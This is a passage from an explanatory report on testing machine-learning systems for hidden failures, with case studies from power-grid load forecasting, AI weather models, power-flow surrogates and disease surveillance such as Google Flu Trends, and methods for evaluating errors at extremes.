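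Three years later, before Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the forecasts were too high instead. PJM, ERCOT and MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, overestimated demand in peak hours by 5% to 12%, according to the financial data firm FactSet. PJM expected 147,347 megawatts on the morning of 27 January, but demand never rose above 140,049 megawatts during the whole cold spell, so that forecast was at least 5% too high. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) gives two reasons. The wind-adjusted temperature was 6 °F (about 3 °C) higher than forecast five days earlier, and schools and government offices stayed closed longer than usual.

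The closures are a blind spot that a better model alone can't remove, because PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m. and schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., ahead of the morning peak between 7 and 9 a.m. An older method would lack the same information at 1 p.m., although a forecaster who hears the news at dawn could still correct the forecast by hand. PJM says remote work has made closures more common, so even a model that had learned the effect of past snow days could underestimate it.

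Testers can separate errors in the weather forecast from errors in the load model by rerunning the load forecast with the temperatures that actually occurred. In an invented example, the original forecast was 50,000 megawatts, the rerun gives 47,000, and customers used 46,000. The weather forecast then accounts for 3,000 megawatts of the error and the load model for 1,000. Without the rerun, a team might work on the load model even though most of the error came from the weather forecast.

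Testers should also measure over-forecasts and under-forecasts separately. FactSet notes that operators often have an incentive to forecast high, because spare capacity is a smaller problem than a shortfall. The errors in Elliott and Fern also ran in opposite directions, so averaging them with their signs would largely cancel them out and make the model look much better than it was in either storm.

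In Texas, part of the gap between forecast and actual demand came from customers who chose to use less. ERCOT (2026) forecast a possible peak of about 84,500 megawatts during Fern, assuming that nobody would reduce demand. Actual demand was lower on 26 and 27 January. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), written within days, listed increased cloud cover among the causes, and later analysis estimated reductions by several types of large customer. A model whose only inputs are the weather and the calendar cannot predict such reductions. Adding electricity prices might help if the training data include enough days with very high prices.

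### Storm hours in a yearly average

Operators usually judge load forecasts by their average percentage error. Silverstein, an expert quoted by S&P Global after Winter Storm Elliott, called this "wholly inappropriate" because "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

An average can hide a few bad days, as an earlier example showed, and a similar invented one gives the size of the miss in megawatts. A forecast is 2% off in 8,712 hours of the year and 15% off in the 48 hours of one storm. The average error is

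(8,712 × 2% + 48 × 15%) / 8,760 = 2.07%

The storm raises the yearly average error by only 0.07 percentage points, but if demand peaks at 50,000 megawatts during the storm, the forecast is off by 7,500 megawatts. The error in those 48 hours would have to exceed 20% to raise the yearly average by 0.1 percentage points.

The average can also lead an operator to choose the worse model. Suppose a rival model is 1.9% off in ordinary hours and 25% off in the storm. Its average error for the year is lower, at 2.03%, but it misses the same peak by 12,500 megawatts. A more useful report would give the error in megawatts for the worst 48 hours of each year, next to the reserve the operator held in those hours.

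### Demand that changes without the weather

The 2020 lockdowns changed electricity demand at every temperature at once, cutting PJM's weekday peaks by about a tenth that spring. Most such changes are slower and harder to see.

Rooftop solar is one blind spot, because in many places the grid operator measures only what customers draw from the grid. In a hypothetical region, customers use 20,000 megawatts at noon and their own panels supply 3,000, so the operator records a demand of 17,000. If clouds cut the panels' output by two thirds, recorded demand rises by 2,000 megawatts even though customers are using no more electricity. A model trained when the region had a third as many panels would predict a rise of only about 670. A regression or a search for similar past days would make the same mistake if it used the same records. Testers can look for the problem by sorting a model's errors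 by cloud cover and by year. Errors that grow every year on days of changeable cloud, but not on dark winter evenings, suggest that unmetered panels are the cause. Adding an estimate of installed panels as an input would help, if the operator keeps it up to date.

Data centres can change demand faster than an hourly forecast can follow. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) dates one such case to July 2024, when a group of data centres suddenly cut their demand. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern grid disturbed the voltage, controls at the data centres reacted, and demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring them back to normal. Other events also removed more than 1,000 megawatts of demand within seconds.

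These losses exposed a blind spot in ordinary engineering software. NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reports that NERC had analysed numerous cases since 2022 and that planning studies had not predicted them. Such studies simulate the physics of the grid, and treating a data centre like a steel mill can make a simulation wrong even if it models the wires correctly.

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its third Level 3 alert, the highest category. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions. Planners should model computing loads separately from other industrial customers and collect the settings at which each site disconnects and reconnects. They should repeat their studies when a site changes use, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Transmission owners should test new sites, where possible, with the voltage raised and lowered by 10%, and install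 recorders that capture what a site does during a fault. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the actions are not mandatory and NERC can't penalise companies for failing to take them. PJM's loss of 3.1 gigawatts, described earlier, came in July, before the reporting deadline.

Accuracy statistics for a load forecast won't reveal this danger, because the forecast can be right for the hour as a whole even if demand collapses for ten minutes of it. Testers have to simulate a fault near each cluster of data centres and assume the whole cluster disconnects. The alert also calls for planners to add the sudden loss of customers to their list of credible events.

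### Learned weather models and record temperatures

Forecasts of heating and cooling demand depend on weather forecasts, which increasingly come from learned systems too. Traditional weather models simulate the atmosphere with the equations of physics. Learned models train on decades of reconstructed weather and predict the next few hours from the present state, then repeat the step to forecast further ahead. Grid operators need to know whether these models can forecast temperatures more extreme than any in their training data.

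Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared learned weather models with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather centre ECMWF. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and strongest winds of 1979 to 2017 for each place and calendar month, then collected every value from 2018 or 2020 that broke one of these records. There were 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records in 2020 alone, though a single heatwave can count many times because it covers many places. Most of the learned models had smaller temperature errors than HRES over all days, but HRES was better on record-breaking days at almost every forecast range.

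The further a temperature went past the old record, the more the learned models underestimated how extreme it was, as if the training data had put a soft cap on their output. Grid forecasts based on these temperatures would therefore predict too little demand in both a record heatwave and a record frost. The learned models also tended to fail on the same events, which limits what an operator gains by averaging them.

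Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the comparison in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Developers trained the models in Zhang's study to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this best on average is the mean of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a day has a 30% chance of 40 °C and a 70% chance of 34 °C. The best forecast by that measure is 35.8 °C, which matches neither outcome. If the local record is 38 °C, a model that has learned the odds perfectly will still miss the record whenever it is broken. HRES runs a single physical simulation, which produces one plausible outcome and so sometimes predicts the extreme.

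Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned models from Google, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. They compared both models with ECMWF's physics ensemble, as issued and after a simple statistical correction fitted to earlier forecasts.

| Forecast | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one the ensemble predicted |
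|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics ensemble with correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

By these figures, the uncorrected physics ensemble has the larger blind spot. Correcting the ensemble removes most of that blind spot but produces too many false alarms, while the learned models predict about the right number of records.

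The result has limits that matter to a grid operator. At weather stations, which measure a single spot rather than the average over a map square, the learned ensembles still missed 50–52% of records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The ranking also depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022 and agreed on only 317,268. The study covers one year and no cold records, so it doesn't establish how well learned ensembles would forecast another winter storm like Elliott. Zhang and colleagues note that learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well, which is somewhat encouraging, but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

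The two studies agree that a single forecast from a model trained on squared error is a poor guide to a record peak, and that the newer ensembles are much better for heat. An operator can lose that advantage by passing only the ensemble's mean to the load forecast. On the invented day above, the load model would receive only 35.8 °C, so whoever set the reserve would not see the 30% chance of a much higher peak. Running the load model once for each ensemble member preserves that information.

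### Hurricanes

Learned models have had their clearest success with extreme weather in forecasting tropical cyclones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, report that for storms in 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Earlier learned models forecast wind strength poorly, but DeepMind's did so better than a specialised US physics model.

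This success depends on what the training data contains. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data without cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested it on 20 storms of category 5, the strongest class. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre. The training data contained no pressures below 988 hectopascals in the tropics. Pressure in the test storms fell below 970, but the model's forecasts barely went below 980. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from the model showed the storm weakening at first, but it actually intensified rapidly.

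Removing a random quarter of the data instead did no such harm, so the smaller training set was not the cause. The model trained without strong storms also forecast ordinary global weather as well as the others did, so an operator who looked only at the usual scores would have had no reason to distrust it. This demonstrates a blind spot clearly, although only in one model from an older generation.

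In the same experiment, when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some of that basin's strongest storms from what it had learned elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai, which a learned model predicted well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that case. A model may therefore be able to predict a local record if something physically similar has happened in another region. Testers can look for comparable extremes worldwide before they mark a condition as having no evidence.

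DeepMind's model does not contradict Sun and colleagues, because its training data include strong storms. Its developers knew that the usual weather maps are too coarse to show a storm's peak winds, so they added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Without such an addition, models still underestimate those winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the general weather model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms in 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they scored, FGN assigned a higher probability to the true position than ECMWF's ensemble did, but its peak winds were too weak. A utility that used FGN to estimate which lines a hurricane will bring down might send its crews to the right county but expect too little damage there.

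### Fast substitutes for power-flow calculations

The calculation behind dispatch, called optimal power flow, looks for the cheapest set of plant outputs *p* that meets demand without breaking a limit:

minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = demand, pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢᵐᵃˣ, and |flow| ≤ limit on every line

That is the simplified "DC" version, which ignores line losses. Here cᵢ is the cost of power from plant *i*. The full "AC" version adds voltages and is much harder to solve. A neural network can act as a fast substitute for the solver. Its developers solve the problem many times for different levels of demand, then train the network to predict plant outputs from demand. The network learns to imitate past solutions, but nothing in its structure forces a new answer to respect the limits, so it may assign a plant more power than it can produce or overload a line.

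Testing on examples can miss such cases. Take an invented network for one plant with a limit of 60 megawatts. For a demand *d* between 0 and 100 megawatts, the network's output is

p = 0.5d + 2 × max(0, d − 90)

The network's output exceeds the plant's limit when demand is above 96. If demand in the test data never goes above 95, the network still passes every test.

Formal verification instead covers every possible input in a region. The max() term, a standard building block of neural networks, has only two states. It is off when *d* is at most 90, and the highest output is then 45. It is on when *d* is above 90, and the highest output is then 70, at *d* = 100. The worst violation in the region is therefore 10 megawatts, and the calculation also gives the demand that causes it.

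*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) applies this idea to larger networks. The method represents each building block by a variable that is either 0 or 1 and writes the rest as linear equations. An optimisation program then searches for the largest violation. With *n* blocks there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, but the program can rule out most of them without checking each one. If it finishes, its answer is exactly the largest violation that any input in the region can cause. Engineers often need to know this worst case, which a clean test on random cases can't show because it only limits how often a network fails.

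Developers can then train networks to have smaller worst-case errors. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) adds a penalty for breaking generator limits during training, which cut the worst violation by at least 25%. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) extends the approach to AC optimal power flow, a harder problem. It uses CROWN, which is faster than an exact search, to calculate a safe upper bound on the network's errors, and penalises that bound during training. For networks that predict plant outputs, verified violations of generator power limits fell by at least 55%. The worst violations of generator voltage limits fell to at most 0.1 of the standard voltage, which would still be serious on a real grid.

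The same study found that verification can fail for networks trained without the penalty, because the calculated bounds on generator power became too loose to be useful. An operator who buys a finished network may therefore be unable to verify it, so before signing the contract, the operator should ask how the developer trained it.

A guarantee also covers only the region and the grid that the engineers specified. If they verified a network for demand up to the previous record, the result doesn't apply when demand exceeds that record. Losing a line changes the equations, so they need to verify the network again for that case. A conventional solver includes the limits in its calculation and normally reports that it found no solution when it cannot meet them. This makes it slower but less likely to produce a silent error of this kind. Neither method can correct a wrong limit or a missing data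 centre in the model of the grid. A sensible approach for operators who want the speed is to calculate the flows that follow from the network's answer, which takes far less time than finding the best answer, and to use the solver if any limit is broken.

### Learned controllers and language-model assistants

A learned controller chooses actions, such as switching a line or charging a battery, usually after practising in a simulated grid. Each action changes the conditions the controller meets next. A test on recorded data can't show these changes, because the recording contains only the consequences of what human operators did. Testers have to let the controller run a simulated grid for whole days and count the days that end in overloads or customers losing power. They should run the same days with the existing fixed rules, and again with no action, since a controller may otherwise get credit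 for days that would have gone well anyway.

The tests should include combinations of outages and faulty measurements. A second simulator, built by different people, is worth the expense because a controller can learn to rely on an error in the simulator it was trained in. Fixed rules should be tested just as carefully. The controls that disconnected the data centres in 2024 presumably followed simple voltage rules that protected each site, and nobody had tested what would happen to the grid when many sites followed them at once.

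Language-model assistants need a different kind of test, because their output is text that can't be checked later against a meter reading. For agents that review outage requests, as at the California grid operator CAISO, testers can plant requests with known faults among real ones and count how many the agents flag. As a made-up example, suppose testers plant 100 faulty requests, ten of each of ten kinds, and the agents flag 96. If all four misses involve pairs of requests that are harmless separately but together cut off a town, the agents miss 40% of the most dangerous kind. Testers should also reword requests and leave out attachments to see whether the agents' verdicts change even though the facts are the same. Human reviewers should get the same planted requests, including late in long shifts, because the agents' miss rate is hard to interpret without the staff's rate for comparison.

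## Finding blind spots in outbreak detection and disease forecasts

Reliable data about disease arrives slowly, so a machine-learning system that tracks disease can be wrong for months before anyone is sure. Google ran such a system in public for almost seven years. Its failures are unusually well documented because outsiders could check its weekly estimates against official counts.

### How Google Flu Trends chose its searches

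Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC, which collects this figure from a network of practices, published it with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google could count searches within a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches and tested how closely each one, on its own, would have reproduced the CDC's figures in nine regions. This meant fitting 450 million small models. They then ranked the searches by average correlation and added them together from the top of the list. The total matched held-out weeks best with 45 searches, so they stopped there. The final model was

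logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + ε

where I is the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that belong to the 45, ε is the error, and logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)). The model was a learned system, but a very simple one. Nearly all the learning went into choosing the searches.

The weakness of that choice was visible at the time. The 100 best searches included some about high school basketball, and the 81st was "oscar nominations". Searches for both rise in winter, as influenza does. The 45 that Google kept looked medical, but the method could not distinguish searches that track influenza from those that simply rise every winter. The CDC also supplied no figures for weeks outside the influenza season, so the model had no summer data to train on.

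The validation could not reveal this because it covered 42 later weeks from another ordinary season. The estimates for those weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that in a pandemic, worried healthy people might search more and inflate the estimates, but the first large error was an underestimate.

### The missed wave of 2009

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", began to spread in the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared Google's estimates with official data for that spring. Nationally, the CDC's network recorded clearly more illness than normal for the season, and Google's estimates showed about 3% of that excess. In New York City, influenza-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency-room visits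 in the worst week. Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

Yet the national estimates for those weeks correlated closely with the official ones (R² = 0.91). Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size, so a model whose output is always one twentieth of the truth correlates perfectly with it. The slope of the line relating the two series does show the problem. In New York it was 0.05, so when illness rose by 10 percentage points, Google's estimate rose by only half a point. Olson and colleagues recommend judging such systems by how well they estimate when an epidemic starts, when it peaks and how large it is.

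*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and the CDC, reports a correlation of only 0.29 for the same wave. The study used a longer period and left out two weeks of intense media coverage, which probably explains much of the difference. A correlation that changes this much with the choice of weeks is a poor basis for trusting a system.

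Their study also suggests why the model failed. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than doctor visits would have predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures. This was a concept shift, because the same volume of searches now corresponded to more illness. People may also search differently in warm months, and some with mild symptoms saw a doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. Searches for "swine flu" were popular but could not have helped the model, because it selected searches by their past correlation with influenza, which excludes the name of a new disease.

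Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new one used about 160 searches, mostly about symptoms, and its correlation with the CDC's figures for the first wave was 0.95. But Google had fitted the model to those same weeks, so the result shows that searches could describe the wave afterward, which is much easier than detecting it. Even after this fitting, the model underestimated the size of the spring wave in New York City by about 70%.

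### Two years of overestimates

The second model tracked the autumn wave of 2009 well at national level and did reasonably well in the mild seasons after it, but then it began to overestimate. In the week of 13 January 2013 it estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for influenza-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%, according to *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues. Olson and colleagues found that the model's estimate of the size of the whole 2012/13 epidemic was 2.7 times the official one, although the correlation was again high.

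An earlier sign came in the first week of January 2012, when the model estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. The estimate was 64% too high, an error that Google's account lists as 1.13 percentage points, the model's largest up to then. From August 2011 to September 2013, the model overestimated in 100 of 108 weeks.

Google attributed the error to heavy news coverage of a severe season, which led healthy people to search for influenza. Its software for removing such surges failed to catch this one. Google had known since 2008 that most spikes caused by news last three to seven days, and had designed the software to detect those, but in 2012/13 searches stayed high for the whole season.

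One anxious winter can't explain two years of high estimates. Another possible explanation is that Google had changed its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Either change could have increased influenza searches even if no more people had influenza. The timing fits, but outsiders could not test the idea properly without Google's list of searches. Google kept the list secret because traffic on one of the searches had risen at once when a newspaper printed it in 2008.

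Poor upkeep may also have contributed, and Google's statements about it conflict. Cook and colleagues describe yearly updates, and Google wrote in 2014 that it had retrained the original model once a year. Copeland and colleagues say Google left the 2009 model unchanged because it was doing well. According to their figures, retraining the same model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate for the January week from 10.56% to 8.21%, removing about two fifths of the error. A different fitting method would have lowered it to 5.82%, although the engineers tried that method after they knew how the season had turned out.

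### Last week's figure as a competitor

A much simpler forecast was available throughout. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, predicted that each week's share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness would equal the CDC's figure for the week before. From March 2007 to August 2015, this rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The rule doesn't include a seasonal pattern, so it adjusted to the 2009 pandemic within a week or so.

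Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, rightly object that such comparisons use the CDC's final figures, which officials did not have at the time. Practices report late, so the CDC revises each week's figure for at least two or three weeks. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with the figures as first released, the simple rule still had a smaller average error than Google, 0.27 points compared with 0.42.

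Kandula and Shaman's more important argument is that Google's estimates were useful when combined with official data. Their model corrected Google's newest estimate each week using the latest three weeks of Google estimates and CDC figures available by then. The correction reduced Google's mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first release. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) similarly found that adding Google's data to past influenza levels reduced the average error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history the model learned from.

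Search data alone predicted less accurately than last week's official figure, but the two together did better than either, so both sides can be right. Anyone testing a surveillance model should therefore run the one-line rule on the same weeks and check whether the model still adds anything once it has last week's figure as an input.

Later systems took up this idea. Google's last model, for the 2014/15 season, learned continuously from CDC data, but Kandula and Shaman found that it was not markedly better than earlier models. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google announced that it would stop running the public site and support specialist research institutions instead. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* combines searches with past influenza levels. *Learning from pandemics* (2026) tested whether searches that tracked the 2009 pandemic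 also track ordinary seasons. One cluster of these searches did better than the full set, perhaps because an out-of-season pandemic separates the searches that follow illness from those that follow winter.

### Forecasts at turning points

Predicting the weeks ahead is harder than estimating the present because a forecaster has to judge when the current trend will end. Suppose weekly hospital admissions run 400, 600, 900, 1,000, 800 (invented numbers). After the third week, a model that extends the 50% weekly growth predicts 1,350 for the fourth, which is 35% too high. A model that repeats the last figure predicts 900, which is only 10% too low, but its prediction for the third week was a third too low.

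In the United States, forecasting hubs for influenza and COVID-19 routinely make such comparisons. Each week, research teams submit predictions for the next few weeks, with ranges, before the outcome is known, so they can't adjust their models to fit it. The hub combines the predictions into an ensemble, then scores the ensemble and each team's predictions against a baseline that repeats the latest value. The ensemble has generally been more reliable than most of the individual models, many of which did no better than the baseline in some seasons. But it has done poorly when cases or hospital admissions suddenly rose or fell. One likely reason is that the teams mostly start from the same recent counts and so share many errors.

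An average score can hide failures at turning points, much as a yearly average hides storm hours in a load forecast. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* 95% of the time, the standard interval score is

(u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which y falls outside the range)

and lower is better. Take one invented team that always gives a range of 800 to 1,200 admissions and another that gives 500 to 1,600. In 19 ordinary weeks admissions are 1,000, so the first team scores 400 each time and the second 1,100. In the twentieth week admissions jump to 1,500. The first team scores 400 + 40 × 300 = 12,400, and the second again scores 1,100. Over all 20 weeks the first team has the better average, 1,000 against 1,100, although its range failed in the only week when a hospital needed warning. Testers should score the weeks around each rise and peak separately. They have to pick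 those weeks afterwards, however, and a model that always predicts a surge will look good in them, so they need both scores.

Tang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 192 papers on language models in public health in *Large Language Models at Population Scale* (2026). They describe some newer forecasting models that use data on policies, travel or virus genetics as well as case counts. These inputs could help at a turning point, since a new variant may appear in genetic data before hospital admissions rise. But they find that most of this work reports accuracy on benchmark datasets, and that fewer studies examine how well forecasts perform with revised data or in a different outbreak.

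### What outbreak scanners miss

Event-based surveillance has a longer chain of possible losses. Someone has to write about an outbreak, the scanner has to collect the text, and a model has to recognise what it describes. If 70% of outbreaks in a region get into print, the scanner collects 80% of those reports, and the model classifies 90% of them correctly, its sensitivity is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 50%

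These figures are invented, but they show how a test can mislead. A developer who starts with articles already collected measures only the last step and reports 90%.

Many published evaluations are of this kind. Tang and colleagues report that language models extract outbreak details from WHO bulletins and global news better than older rule-based programs do. This is useful progress, but a WHO bulletin describes an outbreak that officials have already recognised, in careful official prose. A rumour on a village radio station is different, and a scanner of written news won't collect it. The scanner may also miss closed chat groups, paywalled newspapers and scanned documents.

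Language is another gap. In the survey, 80.7% of the papers used only English data. That figure covers all of public health, and some outbreak detection systems, such as BEACON, read many languages. Still, Tang and colleagues judge coverage of other languages and of poorer countries to be uneven. Reviews can share this gap. Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*, found persistent problems with data quality and bias across 67 studies, but they included only studies published in English.

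Developers often report how far ahead of official figures a system was. One study in Tang's survey, for example, predicted COVID-19 surges from social media an average of 7.63 days early. Average lead times cover only events that eventually appeared in the official data, so they leave out outbreaks that both the system and the official data missed, and they may not reflect false alarms. BlueDot's *How data blackouts and blind spots put organizations at risk* says the company's system detected a cluster of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, a week before the CDC and the WHO issued statements. This shows that the system can find a new disease, but one success isn't enough to calculate its sensitivity, because that also depends on how many outbreaks it missed.

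Most of the surveillance evaluations in the survey also looked back at past events. This is an extra problem for language models, because text from after 2020 contains a great deal about COVID-19. A model trained on that text may pick out an early report from Wuhan because it recognises a famous event. It is fairer to test the model on outbreaks that occurred after its training data ended, or to run the scanner on live news and wait to see whether its alerts prove correct.

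A language model can also misread a text. It may take "no new cholera cases" for a cholera report, treat an article about the anniversary of an epidemic as news, or turn suspected cases into confirmed ones. If a form has a field for the number of deaths and the article doesn't give one, the model may invent it. Testers can write articles containing each of these traps, in each language the agency relies on, and count the errors. They can also require the model to copy out the sentence that supports each fact, and have an ordinary program check that the sentence occurs in the article. This catches many invented facts but not misreadings of genuine sentences, so a person who knows the language still has to check a sample.

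Comparing several sources is a common remedy. Yang, Shan and colleagues, in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (2026), propose that AI agents compare news, wastewater, emergency visits and other signals, and alert people only when several agree. They expect this to reduce false alarms without losing weak signals, but their article is a conceptual proposal and does not measure a working system. The rule would work best where data are plentiful. A district with one newspaper and no wastewater laboratory may not produce enough agreeing signals to trigger an alert, so the rule could miss outbreaks in the places where they are already easiest to miss. Yang and colleagues also name circular reporting as a risk, since several articles can agree only because they repeat the same rumour.

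### When missing data look like missing disease

A chart may fall to zero because an outbreak has ended or because a clinic has stopped reporting, and software that stores both as zero makes them impossible to tell apart. Kandula and Shaman give an example from a data service for researchers that Google introduced after Google Flu Trends. It reports a frequency of 0 for any search made too rarely to pass a threshold, so a zero in a small state can mean that there were too few searches to show. Google Flu Trends also tended to have larger errors in states with smaller populations, and Kandula and Shaman suggest that a similar cut-off may have been one reason.

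A US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 and lasted 43 days interrupted national disease figures just as the respiratory illness season was starting. BlueDot, which sells an alternative source of such information, says CDC updates stopped and states had to work from a patchwork of their own data. States varied in how well they could do this. Umair Shah, a former health director of Washington State, told Scientific American that surveillance is only as strong as its weakest link.

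An interruption like this most affects models whose designers learned from Google Flu Trends to rely on recent official counts. If illness grows by 20% a week (an invented rate) while the last published figure stays in use for six weeks, the true level will be 1.2⁶, or about three times that figure. The original Google model used no official data during the season, so a shutdown would not have changed its estimates, though nobody could have checked them either. Testers can simulate the problem by deleting six weeks of official counts from a past season. The system should respond by widening its range, showing the age of its newest data, or stopping its estimates, and it has a blind spot for interruptions if it continues with the same narrow range.

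Changes in testing have a less obvious effect. Suppose a region runs 1,000 tests one week and finds 100 infections, then runs 400 tests the next week and finds 60. The case count falls by 40%, but the share of positive tests rises from 10% to 15%. The disease may be spreading faster, or doctors may be saving scarce tests for patients who are more likely to be infected, and these two figures aren't enough to tell which. A model given only the case count will report a decline, so it also needs the number of tests and the number of reporting clinics as inputs, with an alarm on both. Ordinary software faults can also drop cases from files after laboratories have found them, as happened in England during the COVID-19 pandemic.

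Some people never appear in the data. According to BlueDot, late and missing reports helped a cholera epidemic in Sudan grow out of control, with more than 50,000 cases and 1,350 deaths in 2025. War had damaged clinics and driven millions of people into crowded camps. In Cuba that year, media reports pointed to widespread symptoms of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, but official case counts were unavailable. US authorities issued a health alert after returning travellers were diagnosed. Travellers are an imperfect sample because they come from places with visitors and flights.

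Developers cannot easily find such gaps by testing, because they need ground truth to fit and check a model. Google could offer Flu Trends only in countries that already counted influenza cases. A good score in those countries is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a country without such counts, where a fast substitute would be most valuable. Learned systems can sometimes help create the missing records. Tang and colleagues describe language models that assign causes of death from interviews with relatives, in parts of sub-Saharan Africa where few deaths are officially registered. The models outperformed the older statistical methods, but someone still has to reach and interview the family.

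### Setting an alert threshold

Outbreaks are far rarer than the summer influenza cases in the earlier example, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Imagine a country with 500 districts, where a program decides every week whether each district has an outbreak. That makes 26,000 district-weeks a year. Suppose 26 of them contain a real outbreak, the program detects 90% of those, and it raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. All the numbers are invented. Then

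true alerts = 26 × 0.90 ≈ 23

false alerts = 25,974 × 0.02 ≈ 520

positive predictive value = 23 / (23 + 520) ≈ 4%

Staff would receive about ten alerts a week, and roughly one in 23 would be real. A supplier could truthfully call this program 98% accurate because it is right in 98% of district-weeks, but a program that never raised an alert would be right in 99.9% of them.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, because only stronger signals would trigger an alert, but the program would also miss more outbreaks. The table shows this trade-off under the assumption that the program's scores follow a bell curve in ordinary weeks and the same curve, shifted upwards, in outbreak weeks. The first row shows the program described above.

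| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Outbreaks found | Outbreaks missed | False alerts a year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 23 | 3 | 520 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 20 | 6 | 130 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 16 | 10 | 26 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 35% | 9 | 17 | 3 | 78% |

As the system issues fewer alerts, each additional missed outbreak spares staff fewer false alerts. Moving from the first row to the second spares them about 120 false alerts for every additional outbreak missed, the next step about 22, and the last only 4. Whether any of these trade-offs is worthwhile depends on the disease and on how long it takes to check an alert. If a phone call to the district is enough, 520 false alerts a year may be acceptable, but they won't be if each one means sending a team.

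A second check can do better than a higher threshold. Suppose staff keep the first row's setting and compare every alert with laboratory results, which confirm 95% of real outbreaks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. They would have 22 real outbreaks and 26 false ones. The third row has the same number of false alerts but only 16 real outbreaks. This assumes that the two checks fail independently. If the second check is another program reading the same news, it will tend to confirm the first one's mistakes, and the gain may largely disappear.

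The 90% in this example would be uncertain in practice. If a program found 23 of 26 outbreaks in a trial year, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 70% to 98%. The 26 also include only the outbreaks that somebody eventually noticed. An agency can estimate how many others occurred by comparing two independent sources. If a scanner finds 20 outbreaks, clinics report 15, and 12 appear on both lists, then the scanner found 12 of the clinics' 15, which suggests that it finds about 80% of all outbreaks. The total is then about 20 / 0.8 = 25. The two lists together contain 23, so both missed about two. If the scanner gets some of its reports from the same clinics, the lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of what both missed will be too low.

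## Tracing how one wrong output spreads within a sector

A load forecast that is 6% too low may cost nothing on one day and leave a town without power on another. Engineers can estimate the damage in advance by picking one plausible error and following it forward, with four questions at each step:

1. Who, or which program, reads the output?
2. What do they do because of it?
3. How soon could that cause harm?
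4. What would reveal the mistake?

If the reader is a program, its own output is the next thing to follow. The trace ends when something catches the error, when spare capacity absorbs it, or when it does harm. An error is recoverable if

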